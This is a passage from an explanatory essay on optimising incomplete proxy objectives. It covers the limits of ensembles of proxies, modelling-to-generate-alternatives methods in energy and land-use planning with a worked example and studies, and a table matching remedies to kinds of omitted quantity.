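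Suppose the score from every member of an ensemble rises with A and B and does not depend on C and D. The lowest of their scores then behaves the same way, so it is itself a subset proxy. By Theorem 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser that settles will still drive C and D to their lowest possible values.

An ensemble helps with omission only when its members leave out different things. If one member scores A + B and another scores C + D, maximising the lower of the two scores leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). But this requires measuring diversity and well-being, and Neth objects to any set of proxies on the same grounds, because it can still miss what nobody can measure.

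### Keeping near-optimal alternatives

People can often recognise a bad plan even if they could not have said in advance what would make it bad. But they need more than one plan to compare, and an optimiser normally gives them only the one that scores best. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) observed that planning problems often have many solutions that score nearly the same but involve very different decisions. Some of these may be much better on issues the model leaves out.

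Their method, called Hop, Skip and Jump, works as follows:

1. Find the best plan for the modelled objectives.
2. Decide how much worse than this a plan may be and still be acceptable.
3. Among the acceptable plans, find one that relies as little as possible on the choices made in earlier plans.
4. Repeat until the new plans are no longer very different, then show them to the people who will decide.

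For a model that minimises cost, the acceptable plans are those that meet all the original constraints and satisfy

cost ≤ (1 + s) · T,

where T is the lowest possible cost and s is the *slack*, the share of extra cost that the planners allow.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of energy. For each unit of energy, one source costs 1.00 and takes up 3 units of land, and another costs 1.04 and takes up 1. The model includes cost but not land. The cheapest plan uses only the first source, costs 100 and takes up 300 units of land. With a slack of 5 per cent, the method looks for a plan that costs at most 105 and uses as little of the first source as possible. That plan uses only the second source, costs 104 and takes up 100 units of land.

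| Slack | Most that the second source can supply | Cost | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 1% | 25 | 101 | 250 |
| 2% | 50 | 102 | 200 |
| 5% | 100 | 104 | 100 |

The alternative saves 200 units of land for an extra cost of 4, so it is better if a unit of land is worth more than 0.02. The planners only have to notice this difference when they compare the plans, and do not need the 0.02 figure before they start.

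The method searches for different plans, which may be worse. If the second source took up 5 units of land instead of 1, the alternative plan would use 500. Someone still has to examine each plan for effects outside the model.

Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried the method on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, and it produced very different land-use patterns that all performed well on the modelled objectives. Energy planners have since adopted the idea. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compares six studies of European and American energy systems. When a plan was allowed to cost 2 per cent more than the cheapest one, wind capacity could change by up to 47 per cent of the cheapest plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68 per cent. Planners therefore have considerable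 room to avoid unpopular sites or use a wider mix of technologies at little extra cost, although these figures are the largest across the six studies and a particular country may have less freedom.

Lombardi and colleagues recommend five levels of use, depending on the time and computing power available:

1. State that a study of the cheapest plan may have overlooked good alternatives.
2. Test any claim that a technology is indispensable by minimising its use within a slightly larger budget.
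3. Show how far the main choices can vary.
4. Map the whole range of near-optimal plans.
5. Develop the plans with the people they will affect, and use their reactions to direct the search.

In the example, the second level is enough to show that the region could do without the first source.

Choosing the slack is partly guesswork. Lombardi and colleagues report that studies usually allow between 2 and 20 per cent, and that there is little evidence of what people will really pay. With too little slack, planners miss good plans. In the earlier sewage example, planners who started from plan B would have found plan C, which saves 28 homes, only if they had accepted a 7 per cent higher cost and a third more pollution.

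Allowing too much slack, or varying the assumptions too many ways, produces more plans than anyone can review. One study cited by Lombardi and colleagues produced more than 50,000 results. Planners can filter them with interactive tools, but only by the features those tools display.

Van de Laar (2025), in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, found that established methods generate many redundant plans. He instead treats each investment as a separate objective and looks for plans that no other plan beats on all of them. For example, a plan that spends €15 million on renewable energy and €6 million on fossil fuels beats one that spends €16 million and €7 million. This makes the list shorter and more varied, but it can remove a plan whose extra capacity would prevent blackouts in a hard winter. Brill's warning that the best plan may lie in the inferior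 region applies here too.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy depends mostly on what the designer can find out about the quantity at risk. Designers can combine remedies, for instance by setting minimum levels for the quantities they measure and keeping the system close to a trusted policy in case they have missed others.

| The omitted quantity | Remedies | What the designer has to know | Main way to fail |
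|---|---|---|---|
| The designer already measures it | Add it to the objective, or set a floor | How to weigh it against the rest, or roughly how much is enough | The optimiser drives it down to a floor that is too low |
| The designer can measure it at a cost | Measure it on samples, and use them to set a target score, a stopping point or the strength of a penalty; choose the indicators again as conditions change | How it responds to the kinds of change the optimiser makes | The optimiser moves beyond what the samples cover |
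| Only people can recognise it | Generate near-optimal alternatives for people to compare; stop when reviewers see things getting worse | How much extra cost is acceptable, and whom to ask | The harm appears late, or reviewers have too many options to examine |
| Nobody has thought of it | Stay close to a trusted policy, penalise side effects in general and keep a version to return to | Which existing policy or state is acceptable | The designer gives up real improvements and keeps the faults of the baseline |
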